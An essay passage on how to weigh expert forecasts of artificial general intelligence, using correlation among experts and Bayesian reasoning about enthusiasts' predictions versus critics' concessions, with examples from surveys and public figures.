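Most researchers have read the same papers, tried the same chatbots and followed the same news, so their agreement depends partly on whether those few sources are right. Even a thousand researchers who agree are less convincing than they would be if each had reached the conclusion separately.

Statisticians can measure how much this matters. Suppose that *n* people make forecasts whose errors have the same spread, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of all the forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of

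*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 4.8. With 2,778 people it is still only about 5, and no sample, however large, can exceed 5. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI researchers. But the 2023 round could easily contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

A few of the people Müller and Bostrom invited belonged to more than one of the survey's four groups. These people answered once, and Müller and Bostrom entered the response in each group, so the total of 170 responses may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

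*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, argues that the recent move towards earlier dates is more credible because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This is stronger evidence than three similar surveys would be, because a badly worded question can't affect a projection of chip production. But the three methods are not fully independent. Prediction market traders can read the surveys, survey respondents can read the projections, and the release of ChatGPT could have influenced all three.

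### Why a critic's concession can count for more

The people who predict AGI most confidently often have something to gain from the prediction. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. The article notes that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computers and power. Both men may be sincere, and they know their own systems better than outsiders do. But they would have a reason to talk this way even if the evidence were weak, so readers can't learn much about the evidence from their statements alone.

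A statement is strong evidence when the speaker would be much more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. Take a reader who gives some event a 30 percent chance. An enthusiast would predict it with 95 percent probability if it were really going to happen, and with 90 percent probability if it weren't. Hearing the prediction should raise the reader's estimate only to 31 percent. A critic who dislikes the whole idea would concede the event 40 percent of the time if it were coming and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The concession should raise the estimate to

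(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 63 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why supporters like to quote their opponents. Supporters are right to quote a concession if it weakens the critic's own case, but many concessions in this debate barely do. Allen and Greaves wrote that a singularity "might one day occur", which didn't weaken their argument because it was about 2045. Gordon Moore used "even if" to make another point.

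Critics also have interests. Bill Joy's warning about intelligent robots depended on their being possible, so his acceptance of them was part of his argument, not a reluctant admission. Yann LeCun rejects the usual route to human-level AI but has founded a company to pursue a different one, which gives him a reason to say that such machines are coming. François Chollet's 2017 statement that civilisation would create superhuman AI is better evidence, because he was trying to show that fears of an intelligence explosion were mistaken, and could have done so more easily by denying that superhuman machines would ever exist.

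Supporters can also find concessions just by looking at enough critics. If there are 200 published critics and each has a 10 percent chance of conceding an event that will never happen, a reader who checks them all will find about 20 concessions. Those quotations would look convincing together, even though the event would never happen. A fair count has to include the critics who were given the opportunity to concede and said no, as Pinker did.

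When enthusiasts admit something that weakens their own case, the admission deserves extra weight for the same reason that a critic's does. Vinge conceded that if single neurons compute enough, there might never be a Singularity. The company researcher who told Field that self-improvement would continue gradually worked in a place where belief in rapid progress is common.

The forecasts of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment are better evidence than the views of most of the famous critics. Most of these sceptics were superforecasters with good records on other subjects, and they put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90 percent, even though a much lower figure would have helped their side of the argument. They did not make the same concession about an intelligence explosion.
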